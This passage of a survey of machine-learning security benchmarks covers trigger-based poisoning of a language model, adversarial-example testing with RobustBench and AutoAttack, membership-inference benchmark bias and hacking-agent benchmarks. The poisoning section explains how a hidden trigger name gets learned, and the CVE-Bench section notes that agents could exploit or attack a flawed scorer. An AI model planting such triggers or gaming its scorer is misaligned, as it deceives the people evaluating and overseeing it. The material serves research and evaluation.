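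The clean data can matter as much as the poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers generated by another model that was instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list included the name Michael, and none of the lists contained German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists requested without the name, it answered in German on 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. They argue that the model needs examples without the name to learn that the name makes the difference.

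This need not contradict Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data had little effect on fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning data always included equal numbers of harmful requests with and without the trigger, so the model had a contrast to learn from in every test. Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits, so researchers could have discovered it without a large model.

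A poisoning benchmark has to specify the clean training examples as well as the poisoned ones. Geiping and colleagues released only their poisoned images, but each comes with the identifier of the CIFAR-10 or ImageNet image it replaces, so another team can rebuild the whole training set.

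## Adversarial examples: RobustBench and its fixed attack

Attackers can also target a trained model with adversarial examples, images changed so slightly that a person still sees the same object but the model gives a wrong answer. Many researchers train models to resist these changes, and they used to test the models with attacks they chose themselves. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) tests all of these models with the same attack and ranks them on a public leaderboard.

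### Robust accuracy and the limit on changes

A benchmark has to limit the change, because anyone can fool a model by replacing a photo of a cat with one of a dog. Researchers usually write the limit as a bound on a norm, a measure of the change's size. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single color value. If δᵢ is the change to the *i*-th value and ε is the limit, the attacker must satisfy:

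max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Software usually divides color values by 255, their maximum. With a limit of 8/255, a pixel with the values (120, 200, 64) may become (128, 192, 70) but not (129, 200, 64). The attacker may change every pixel this way at once.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can measure it directly, because a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, each with up to 17 allowed whole-number settings, which gives up to 17^3,072 versions to check. Researchers instead run an attack that searches for a change that makes the model misclassify the image, and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A better attack might find changes that this one missed, so the measured score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

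If each team chose its own attack, a team with a weaker attack would report a higher robust accuracy for the same model. The attack is therefore part of the benchmark, just as the images are. Croce and colleagues describe a model whose creators reported a robust accuracy of 52.4 percent. RobustBench's standard attack reduced it to 18.5 percent, and a stronger attack reduced it to 7.4 percent.

### What RobustBench fixed

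In the maximum norm, the limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. RobustBench also ranks models under the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with a limit of 0.5 on the two CIFAR datasets. It tests CIFAR-10 models on all 10,000 test images. Testing on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take too long, so Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 at random and published the list.

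The attack is AutoAttack, which runs four searches in turn:

1. The first search calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each color value to make the model's error larger. It takes a step in that direction, brings any value that exceeds the limit back within it, and repeats. It adjusts the size of its steps automatically.
2. The second works in the same way but measures error by comparing the model's score for the correct class with its scores for other classes. Multiplying all the scores by the same number does not affect this measure.
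3. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong answer.
4. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so it can succeed where gradients are misleading.

Each search runs only on the images for which the previous searches found no harmful change. In the README for the RobustBench software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate the first two searches on 50 images. The model classified 46 correctly before any attack. The first search found harmful changes for 19 of those and the second for one more, so the model withstood both searches on 26 of the 50 images, or 52 percent.

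AutoAttack has no settings for a team to tune. It uses random starting points, but when Croce and colleagues repeated the test four times on each of four models, the standard deviation was at most 0.018 percentage points. A full test took 1.6 to 15.1 hours on one graphics processor.

The maintainers run the test themselves and ask each team for a public paper and the model's weights (its learned numbers). Until a team supplies the weights, its entry counts as "unverified". With the teams' permission, the maintainers publish many of the weights in a collection called the Model Zoo, so other researchers can try new attacks on the same models.

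### Excluded defenses and corrected scores

RobustBench accepts only models that meet three conditions:

- Their gradients are generally not zero. A model that first rounds every color value to a few levels breaks this rule, because a tiny change usually has no effect on its output. The gradient then gives an attack no direction, although harmful changes may still exist.
- They give the same output every time for the same image.
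- They do not run an optimization procedure while classifying, since this makes gradients very hard to calculate.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules could discourage research on the excluded defenses. They argue that such defenses often block standard attacks without making the model much more robust, and they offer to relax the rules once someone finds a reliable standard test. Later evidence supports their caution. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that the apparent robustness of defenses that use an image generator to clean each input collapsed once researchers calculated the gradients correctly and allowed for randomness.

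AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even an eligible model. On the model that fell to 7.4 percent, Square Attack had outperformed the gradient-based searches by more than 10 points, a sign that the gradients were unhelpful. AutoAttack now warns users when this gap exceeds 0.2 points. Anyone can also submit an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular model, and the leaderboard shows the lowest score from any attack next to the AutoAttack score.

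One such correction changed the top of the leaderboard. MeanSparse is an operation that researchers add to a finished model to suppress small variations in its internal features. According to RobustBench, it appeared to improve the best CIFAR-10 model, until an adaptive attack replaced the gradient of the added operation with an approximation. The same happened on CIFAR-100:

| Dataset | Model without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
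|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In both cases, an apparent gain of about 2 points became a small loss. Keeping both scores leaves the AutoAttack column comparable over time while the other column is updated for new attacks, but readers can use the wrong score. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still named the MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28 percent.

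### Image resizing and software versions

ImageNet photos vary in size, and models differ in how they resize and crop them. RobustBench treats resizing and cropping as part of a model's design and applies the same limit of 4/255 to every model's input. Croce and colleagues concede that this makes the attacks not fully comparable, because a model with larger input images gives the attacker more values to change.

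Croce and colleagues also found that different versions of PyTorch and torchvision, the software that runs the models and prepares the images, could change a model's ordinary accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight of the 5,000 images. For comparison, the two best ImageNet models in the README have robust accuracies of 59.68 and 59.56 percent, a difference of six images. To prevent such software differences, they required one version of each program.

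RobustBench also tests models on images with fog, blur and other distortions. Until May 2022, the ImageNet version of this test enlarged and cropped images that were already the right size. Removing this step reversed the order of the top two models. The code that loads a model can also affect its score. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of robustbench* lists a correction to one CIFAR-100 model that had scored poorly because the software did not rescale its input.

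A paper should therefore report the software version, but RobustBench's version numbers are ambiguous. Version 1.1 of the code is listed as a September 2022 release on Ecosyste.ms but as a March 2025 release on PyPI (2025), the main public repository for Python software. The README recommends installing the newest code from GitHub, which can change at any time, and warns that automatic model downloads may fail with the older stable version. Reporting the exact commit identifier and a checksum for the weights would remove the ambiguity.

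### How many images a comparison needs

If a model's true robust accuracy is *p* and a test has *n* randomly chosen images, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 10,000, it is √(0.21/10,000), or 0.46 percentage points.

Two models tested on the same images are easier to compare than two models tested on different ones, because only the images on which their results differ affect the comparison. If these make up a share *d* of the test, the standard error of a small difference between the scores is about √(*d*/*n*). The last two columns below give the smallest difference that exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for 95 percent confidence:

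| Test images | Standard error of one score | Clear difference, same images (*d* = 10%) | Clear difference, separate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.45 points | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 5,000 | 0.65 points | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.46 points | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |

The 10 percent value for *d* is an assumption. The results file that RobustBench's software creates for each model contains overall scores, not per-image results, so finding the real value requires running the models again. If *d* were 20 percent, the differences in the third column would have to be 1.4 times as large.

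With 10,000 images, researchers can be confident that the best CIFAR-10 model, at 73.71 percent, beats the third, at 71.59 percent. Its 0.61-point lead over the second is borderline. On ImageNet, the six-image gap between the top two models is far too small to show which is better. If their results differed on 500 images, chance would typically shift the gap by about 22 images. At that rate of disagreement, confirming a gap as small as the one observed would take about 270,000 images, more than five times ImageNet's validation set.

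A quick test on a small sample can be off by several percentage points. The model in the README's demonstration scored 52 percent on 50 images after two of AutoAttack's four searches, but its official score, after all four, is 59.53 percent. Extra attacks can only lower a score on the same images, so the 50 images must have been harder than average for this model. The standard error for 50 images is about 7 percentage points.

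*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) introduces CC1M, a dataset of a million images, and reports gaps between results on small and million-image test sets. With *d* at 10 percent, a million images could detect a difference as small as 0.06 points. But CC1M's images come from a different collection than ImageNet's validation set, so a model's score could also change because the images differ in kind.

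### Overfitting to AutoAttack

A team that knows the attack in advance can design a model that resists AutoAttack but not other attacks. MeanSparse shows that this can happen, whether or not its creators intended it. Adaptive attacks are the main safeguard, and Croce and colleagues also promise to replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently does better with similar compute. Outside attacks do not always make much difference, and they lowered the scores of the top three CIFAR-10 models of 2021 by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. But some models receive more scrutiny than others, so a high score may only mean that nobody has tried hard to break the model. Talluri mentions an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models, but does not say by how much.

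Finding a better attack requires comparing attacks fairly, which is difficult because some use far more computation than others. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. A forward pass calculates the model's output, and a backward pass calculates the gradient.

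They compared attacks over a range of limits instead of only at 8/255. For each attack, they plotted robust accuracy against the limit and measured the area *A* under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. They also combined the best result from any attack on each image into an ideal attack with area *A*\*. If *A*₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds, an attack's "optimality" is:

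(*A*₀ − *A*) / (*A*₀ − *A*\*)

Suppose a model's ordinary accuracy is 90 percent and the ideal attack fools it on every image at a limit of 10/255. In units of 1/255, *A*₀ is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If *A*\* is 3 and an attack has an area of 4, its optimality is (9 − 4) / (9 − 3), or 83 percent.

The best attacks on CIFAR-10 in the maximum norm were two versions of APGD, a gradient method, which scored 97.6 and 97.5 percent. AutoAttack's first two searches use APGD, so this result supports RobustBench's choice of AutoAttack. None of the top attacks in any norm reached 100 percent on either dataset, which supports combining several attacks.

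The same attack could perform very differently in different software. On ImageNet, APGD's optimality was 97 percent in one library and 39.1 percent in its creators' code, which used a different measure of error by default. In a CIFAR-10 test with a different norm, its optimality was about 91 percent in the creators' code and 26 percent in the ART library, which restarted the search five times and used up its allowance. Cinà and colleagues kept each library's default settings, so a low result does not mean that the method itself is weak. Because results varied this much, "tested with APGD" is not enough to identify an attack, just as "tested on CICIDS2017" is not enough to identify a dataset.

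### Small images and detectable changes

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are so large that simple software can detect them. They attacked an undefended network and trained a random forest to recognize altered images by how rapidly their colors vary from place to place. For comparison, they used attacks such as DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that works. Both attacks in this table fooled the network every time:

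| Images | AutoAttack images the detector missed | Unaltered images it flagged in the AutoAttack test | DeepFool images it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | 0% | 8% | 53% |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels wide | 11% | 34% | 53% |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels wide | 4% | 39% | 48% |

The false positive rates in the third column, which Lorenz and colleagues do not report, follow from the F1 scores and miss rates if the test had equal numbers of altered and unaltered images. A detector that rejects a third of ordinary ImageNet photos would be useless in practice. A second detector, which could also examine the network's internal activity, missed at most 0.3 percent of AutoAttack's ImageNet images at these two sizes and, by the same calculation, flagged less than 1 percent of unaltered ones.

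Lorenz and colleagues also argue that results on small images may not hold for larger ones, because AutoAttack becomes easier to detect as resolution rises. The first detector's results are weak evidence that detection gets easier. It missed fewer altered images at 64 pixels than at 32, but it also flagged more unaltered ones, so it may have become more likely to flag any image.

These experiments do not measure robust accuracy. AutoAttack searches for a harmful change within the limit and is not designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for smaller or less regular changes. A fair test of a model with a detector would require the attack to fool both.

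Much machine learning security research relies on small images, which remains a concern. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on related image collections. But those images are small too, so the ImageNet leaderboard provides better evidence about larger photos.

### Realistic attacks and fair comparisons

Real attackers do not have to stay within a norm limit. They can rotate an image or put a sticker on an object, which changes some color values by far more than 8. Croce and colleagues agree that resistance to small changes is necessary but not sufficient, and that a good score does not guarantee safety in use. They defend the limits partly because models that resist small changes are useful for other purposes, such as adaptation to a new task.

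Models that are robust within a norm can perform worse than ordinary models on other image changes. In a README example with 1,000 images in heavy fog, an ordinary model was 74.4 percent accurate, while three models trained to resist adversarial examples scored between 22.0 and 38.8 percent. Such training does help on average across all the distortions in that collection.

Bunzel compared 96 of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images.

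The leaderboard is a poor guide to which training method is best, according to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), because its entries differ in model design, training budget and use of artificial images. Design alone can change a score by several points. In the README, three models from one 2021 paper, all trained with generated data, scored 66.10, 63.38 and 58.50 percent, in order from the largest network to the smallest. The top CIFAR-10 entry used 300 million artificial images, 6,000 times the number in the dataset's own training set. RobustBench lists each model's design and notes its use of extra data, so readers can look for similar entries, but a controlled comparison would require new training runs.

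### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model was still one from 2024, with a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent. The best score in March 2021 was 66.56 percent. The benchmark is far from saturated, because the top model classifies 93.68 percent of unaltered images correctly, but AutoAttack turns correct classifications into errors on about a fifth of the test images.

Maintenance of RobustBench appears to have slowed or stopped. As of September 2025, Ecosyste.ms dated the last code change to March 31, 2025, and as of April 2026, the newest release on PyPI was from April 11, 2025. All 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel collected from the maximum-norm leaderboard for a July 2026 paper date from 2018 to 2024. Researchers can still use the old entries as a fixed reference, but newer models may be more robust than the top one.

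## Membership inference: when a split by date gives the answer away

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a text, image or record was in a model's training data. Researchers call items that were in the training data members and all others non-members. They use these attacks to check whether a model leaks private records, whether its developer trained on copyrighted books, and whether test questions ended up in the training data. Splitting data by date suits tests of malware detectors, but in a membership inference benchmark it can reveal the answer, because a text's age shows whether it is a member.

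### How an attack scores a text

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Training raises these probabilities for the training texts, so the simplest attack calculates the model's average loss on a text and guesses "member" if the loss is low. For a text of *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*(token | earlier tokens)

The weakness of this attack is that simple or repetitive texts have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. Other attacks try to correct for this:

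- Zlib divides the loss by the size of the text after compression.
- The reference attack subtracts the loss of a second model on the same text.
- Min-K% Prob looks only at the least probable tokens, typically 20 percent of them. It assumes that an unfamiliar text contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities.

To test an attack, researchers give it a mixture of members and non-members and calculate its AUC. If both groups come from the same distribution, as when researchers split one collection at random, an attacker without access to the model can only guess and gets an AUC of about 0.5. Any higher score must then come from the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the groups differ. If every training text began with the same odd phrase and no other text did, anyone could identify the members without using the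 model.

### WikiMIA: old pages against new pages

Few developers disclose their training data, so researchers seldom know for certain what a model has seen. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) used dates to infer this. The non-members in their benchmark, WikiMIA, are 394 Wikipedia pages about events, all created after the start of 2023. The members are 394 older pages, from before 2017 according to one passage of the paper and before 2016 according to another. A model trained between those dates cannot have seen the new pages and has very probably seen the old ones, because many developers train on Wikipedia. On this benchmark, Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best earlier attack.

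The labels are probably right, but the groups differ in more than membership. Suppose a similar benchmark has 100 members and 100 non-members, and someone notes the latest year mentioned in each text. These counts are invented:

| Latest year in the text | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | 80 | 4 |
| No year | 20 | 6 |
| 2023 or later | 0 | 90 |

A rule that labels a text "member" whenever the latest year it mentions is 2022 or earlier finds 80 percent of the members at a false positive rate of 4 percent. If the rule also ranks texts without a year above those that mention 2023 or later, its AUC is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.93 = 0.97. Because the rule doesn't use the model's output, it would get the same score against any model, including an untrained one.

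If someone instead split the same 200 texts at random, each group would contain about 42 of the 84 texts in the top row. The rule would flag about 42 percent of each group, and its AUC would be about 0.5.

### Attacks that never query the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried this kind of rule on WikiMIA. They extracted the dates from each text and checked whether the latest was before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the rule found 52.3 percent of members, while the best published attack found 43.2 percent. They then trained a classifier on the words in 80 percent of the texts, and it found 94.7 percent of the members in the rest.

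They call such methods "blind" because they never use the model under attack. On all eight datasets they examined, a blind method beat the best published result. Four of them are:

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Recall at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (excerpts from books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg (out-of-copyright books) | Recall at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
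| Scientific papers from two successive months | Recall at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The last two comparisons are less exact, because the original datasets were not public and Das and colleagues had to rebuild them. They also trained their word classifiers on labeled members and non-members, which many of the published attacks did not use. The results therefore leave open the possibility that the attacks extract something from the models, but they show that nobody can tell from these datasets how much of an attack's score comes from the model and how much from the choice of texts.

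Removing the dates does not solve the problem. Both groups in the Gutenberg dataset contain only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg added the non-members later, after changing the format of its prefaces, so the ending of a web address (.htm or .html) helped to tell the groups apart. Among the papers from successive months, those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase from one conference's template.

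Meeus, Shilov and colleagues released similar findings the same week in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024). Their word classifier had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, and years were among its most useful words. On a set of paper abstracts, which rarely mention dates, it still reached 0.60 using words such as "training" and "github", which reflected a change of topics. They counted at least ten new attacks tested on such datasets. Other researchers had used the datasets to judge whether a model had "unlearned" a text or whether a watermark protected privacy, so the problem could also have led to false conclusions about defenses.

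### MIMIR: a random split of known training data

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) avoided a split by date by using the Pile, a public text collection randomly split into training and test parts. They attacked the Pythia models, which were trained on the training part. Their benchmark, MIMIR, has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of several sources, with each text cut to at most 200 words.

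None of the five attacks reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub. Against the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the loss attack scored 0.516 on Wikipedia and the reference attack 0.579. With 1,000 texts in each group, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.013, so the loss attack's score could easily be due to chance. The reference attack's score probably is not, but it is far too low to identify individual texts reliably.

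Duan and colleagues then kept the same attacks and model but replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The AUC rose to 0.680 for the loss attack and 0.796 for the reference attack. This is the clearest evidence that a split by date can produce a high score on its own, because only the non-members had changed.

They give two explanations for the low scores on the random split. First, the models had trained on a huge amount of text only about once, and attacks worked better on models that had trained on the same text several times. Second, many non-members shared passages with the training data.

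### The dispute over filtering shared text

To measure shared text, Duan and colleagues checked every run of seven consecutive words in a text against the training data. In the average Wikipedia non-member, 32.5 percent of these runs also appeared there (another passage in the paper gives 39.3 percent). For GitHub the figure was 76.9 percent. It is debatable whether a text counts as unseen if the model has trained on most of its phrases.

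MIMIR's main version therefore leaves out non-members that share more than 80 percent of their 13-word runs with the training data. A stricter version keeps only those that share at most 20 percent of their seven-word runs. Meeus and colleagues ran their word classifier on both versions and on an unfiltered random split. This table combines its AUC with that of Duan and colleagues' loss attack on the largest model:

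| Source | Blind, no filter | Blind, main version | Blind, strict version | Loss attack, main version | Loss attack, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GitHub | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

The strict filter makes the non-members unusual but leaves the members unchanged. On PubMed Central, the classifier that never uses the model does as well as the attack that uses it. Duan and colleagues had warned about this and wrote that they were not suggesting that researchers filter their benchmarks this way.

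Researchers still disagree about the main version. Meeus and colleagues consider it sound apart from GitHub, while Wang and colleagues object to filtering only the non-members. For example, a collection might contain two copies of a rare document. If both fall in the training part and its creators remove duplicates there, one copy remains. If both fall in the test part, both remain, because the filter compares test texts only with training texts. The two parts then no longer have the same distribution. Removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it would avoid this problem, but nobody can do that once the model has been trained.

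Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, find the main version's limit of 80 percent too lenient, because texts that consist mostly of training text can still count as non-members.

Part of this disagreement is about what an attack should detect. A well-known quotation from a novel may appear on thousands of websites, so a model can have learned it without being trained on the novel. Someone investigating a copyright violation needs an attack that works despite such overlap. In a study of what a model memorizes, the overlap mostly makes it less clear which texts should be labeled as members.

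Researchers still use MIMIR. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) cites its random shuffle as a reason to trust it, and *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) reports results separately for three filter settings. Separate results are necessary because the same attack on the same model can score 0.51 or 0.78 depending on the filter setting.

### Remedies and newer benchmarks

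Meeus and colleagues discuss four ways to build a fairer test:

- **Use a random split made before training.** On MIMIR's main version without GitHub, none of the attacks they ran against a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters scored above 0.54.
- **Plant invented texts.** The training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, contained artificial sequences that nobody would write by chance. Freshly generated sequences served as non-members. The AUC of an attack that uses a second model rose from 0.54 for sequences repeated 10 times to 0.70 for those repeated 1,000 times. Ordinary texts seldom recur so often.
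- **Fine-tune a finished model on a random part of a small dataset.** This is affordable, but the results may not hold for pretraining.
- **Choose texts from just before and just after the training cutoff.** With papers from February and March 2023, the word classifier's AUC fell to 0.53, compared with 0.69 for a wider range of dates.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues found a way to get a random split from existing models. Pythia's developers shuffled the training texts, published the order and saved copies of the model during training. Wang and colleagues used the copy from step 97,000 of 143,000, with texts from earlier steps as members and texts from later steps as non-members. This splits the texts by when they were used in training, which is unrelated to when they were written because the order was shuffled. The later texts must come from the first pass through the data, because Pythia's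 training made about one and a half passes and a text from step 120,000 had very probably appeared before step 97,000 as well.

Their blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 0.487 and 0.513, all within about one standard error of 0.5. These results apply to attacks that need little compute. Wang and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Hayes and colleagues in which a stronger attack succeeded on pretraining data, but that attack requires pretraining many additional models, which was beyond their own resources.

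OLMo-Detect, released in October 2026, uses matched groups instead of a random split. Shi, Xiang and colleagues used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They chose non-members that share less than 20 percent of their 13-word runs with that data, then searched for members with similar word frequencies and, where possible, similar dates and quality. A blind classifier scored 0.50 on average. The two best of 18 attacks scored 0.68, and one of them was Zlib, a simple method from 2021.

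The scores behind that average differed widely between kinds of text. The more effective attacks averaged 0.86 on texts from purpose-built mathematics datasets and 0.59 on everything else. On one set of school mathematics problems, Zlib's AUC against the largest model was 0.99. Some of the other scores may still reflect the selection, because the overlap filter applied only to non-members. A classifier given only the chosen texts cannot detect whether the non-members' phrases are rarer in the training data than the members' phrases.

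Shi, Xiang and colleagues also built a version with unmatched members, which changed one attack's AUC by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the loss-based attack's AUC rose by 0.29 and Zlib's fell by 0.31. A biased benchmark can therefore make a working attack look ineffective, as well as make a useless one look effective.

### Many weak signals

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference does work on language models if the attacker tests many documents together. Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.55 on single texts, and its scores are normally distributed with the same spread for members and non-members. By a rough calculation, averaging the scores of 100 independent texts would raise the AUC to about 0.90.

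A bias in the benchmark grows in the same way. A blind method that scores 0.52 on single texts, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 1,000 texts per group, would score about 0.69 on averages of 100 texts. Tests of whole books or collections therefore need a less biased split than tests of single passages.

### Choosing the split from the claim

The right split depends on the claim a researcher wants to test. A team has to test a detector on newer programs to claim that it will work on next year's malware, but needs two groups of texts that differ only in membership to claim that a model reveals which texts it trained on. Duan and colleagues note that separating old training texts from newer writing can also be useful, but it is a different task, and on WikiMIA a date rule did this better than the best published attack.

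Only a model's developers can randomly split its data before training, and both Das and colleagues and Wang and colleagues ask them to publish such a split. Where none exists, researchers can try to estimate the results it would have given. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) describes a method that uses the available non-members to predict how an attack would score non-members from the same distribution as the training data. Papers that rely on such corrections, or on matched groups, should report a blind baseline next to every attack. A high blind score shows that the groups differ, but a score of 0.5 does not prove that they are the same, because a better classifier might find a difference.

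## AI agents in cybersecurity tests: public tasks and private cyber ranges

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. To test how well agents can hack, researchers give them a computer system to attack and a goal to reach. A benchmark for agents must therefore keep the whole running system the same, including its network, software and data. Two public benchmarks are Cybench, a set of short hacking exercises, and CVE-Bench, a set of real vulnerabilities in web applications. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, keeps its simulated company networks private. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest of these networks in every completed run.

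### What has to stay the same

Suppose two teams test the same model on the same vulnerable website. One team gives its agent two hours and no internet access. The other allows two days and lets the agent search the web, where somebody has posted the solution. Both teams could truthfully report a score for the same model on the same benchmark. To make such scores comparable, a benchmark has to fix all of these parts:

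| Part of the test | How a change can alter the score |
|---|---|
| Software images (saved copies of each machine) | A security update can remove the vulnerability |
| Dependencies (other software the target needs) | A newer library can stop the target from starting, so no agent can succeed |
| Network rules | Internet access can let an agent find a published solution |
| Starting access | A password or an open connection can let an agent skip part of the task |
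| Time and cost limits | A low limit can turn a slow success into a failure |
| The agent's tools and instructions | A suitable tool can do part of the work |
| The model's safeguards | A capable model that refuses to hack gets a low score |
| Scorer | An easier goal counts more attempts as successes |

Token limits greatly affect results when agents work for hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes tests on an AISI network in which each run could use up to 100 million tokens. In the tests that AISI reported in December, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). With a limit of 50 million, at least half of its successful runs would have failed.

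Safeguards can even reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. With safeguards on, Astra might therefore score lower on a hacking test even if it is the better hacker.

### Cybench: exercises with a known answer

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 exercises from four "capture the flag" competitions, where teams look for a weakness in a program or file and use it to retrieve a secret text, the flag. An agent scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 if it does not.

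The agent works in a Docker container built from an image that all the tasks share, and any server it has to attack runs in a separate container. An automatic check runs each task's solution script to confirm that the task can still be solved. Without this check, a broken task would look like one too hard for any agent.

The competitions also provide a measure of each task's difficulty, the time the first successful human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, the best of eight models, working without hints, solved only tasks that had taken the first team 11 minutes or less.

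Because most tasks were too hard for these models, Zhang and colleagues also divided each task into smaller questions that lead to the flag. In one example, GPT-4o missed only the second of five questions. The last question asks for the flag, so the model scored 0.8 overall and 1 for the flag. Neither score shows whether it would have found the flag without the questions, so a paper has to state which kind of score it reports.

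Giving the models web search, or a different way of running commands, improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results and worsened GPT-4o's. A team that tested both models with only one set of tools could have misjudged the gap between them.

Zhang and colleagues chose recent exercises to limit contamination. Nearly half appeared after December 2023, the training cutoff of every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models lack this protection because their training data may include the exercises, the solution scripts and the paper, which prints one task's flag. Maintainers could place a new random flag in the target before each run, which would prevent an agent from submitting a memorized flag, although it could still use a memorized method to find the new one.

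### CVE-Bench: the same vulnerabilities with a new scorer

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 40 real vulnerabilities in free web applications. All entered the public CVE list between May 1 and June 14, 2024, with a "critical" severity rating. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as changing the database or logging in as the administrator. In the "one-day" version, the agent gets the public description of the vulnerability, and in the "zero-day" version it has to find the vulnerability itself.

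With the description and five attempts per task, an agent designed for Cybench exploited one of the 40 vulnerabilities. Teams of agents with more suitable tools exploited five.

Two later versions changed what the benchmark counts as a success. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), which tests a self-improving hacking agent, version 2.0 corrected flaws that an audit had found in the original evaluation. In version 2.1.0, uploading a file to the server no longer counts as a success, and the agent must make the server run code. An agent that only uploads a file could therefore succeed in version 2.0 and fail in 2.1.0 with the same actions on the same website.

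*CyberEvolver* also lists a score of 90 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on version 1.0. That score apparently covers only 34 of the 40 tasks. The score on all 40 would be between 76.5 percent, if the model failed the other six, and 91.5 percent, if it solved them. Both figures are far above the best result from March 2025, which was 12.5 percent. Much of the rise probably reflects better models, but the vulnerabilities had been public for more than a year and a half by February 2026, and a stronger agent may also have found more ways to benefit from flaws in the scorer.

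In the original design, the scorer runs in the same container as the website. Zhu and colleagues forbid agents to attack the scorer, but running it outside the container would be safer than relying on a rule. The scorer also counts an unresponsive website as a successful attack, so a crash with another cause could count as a success. A team can easily check for such errors by scoring an agent that does nothing. Any points that agent gets come from errors in the test, much as a blind baseline in membership inference reveals existing differences between member and non-member data.

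### How public tests wear out

SWE-bench Verified is a well-known example from general software work. It is a set of programming problems from real open-source projects, and its scorer runs tests on each model's solution. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

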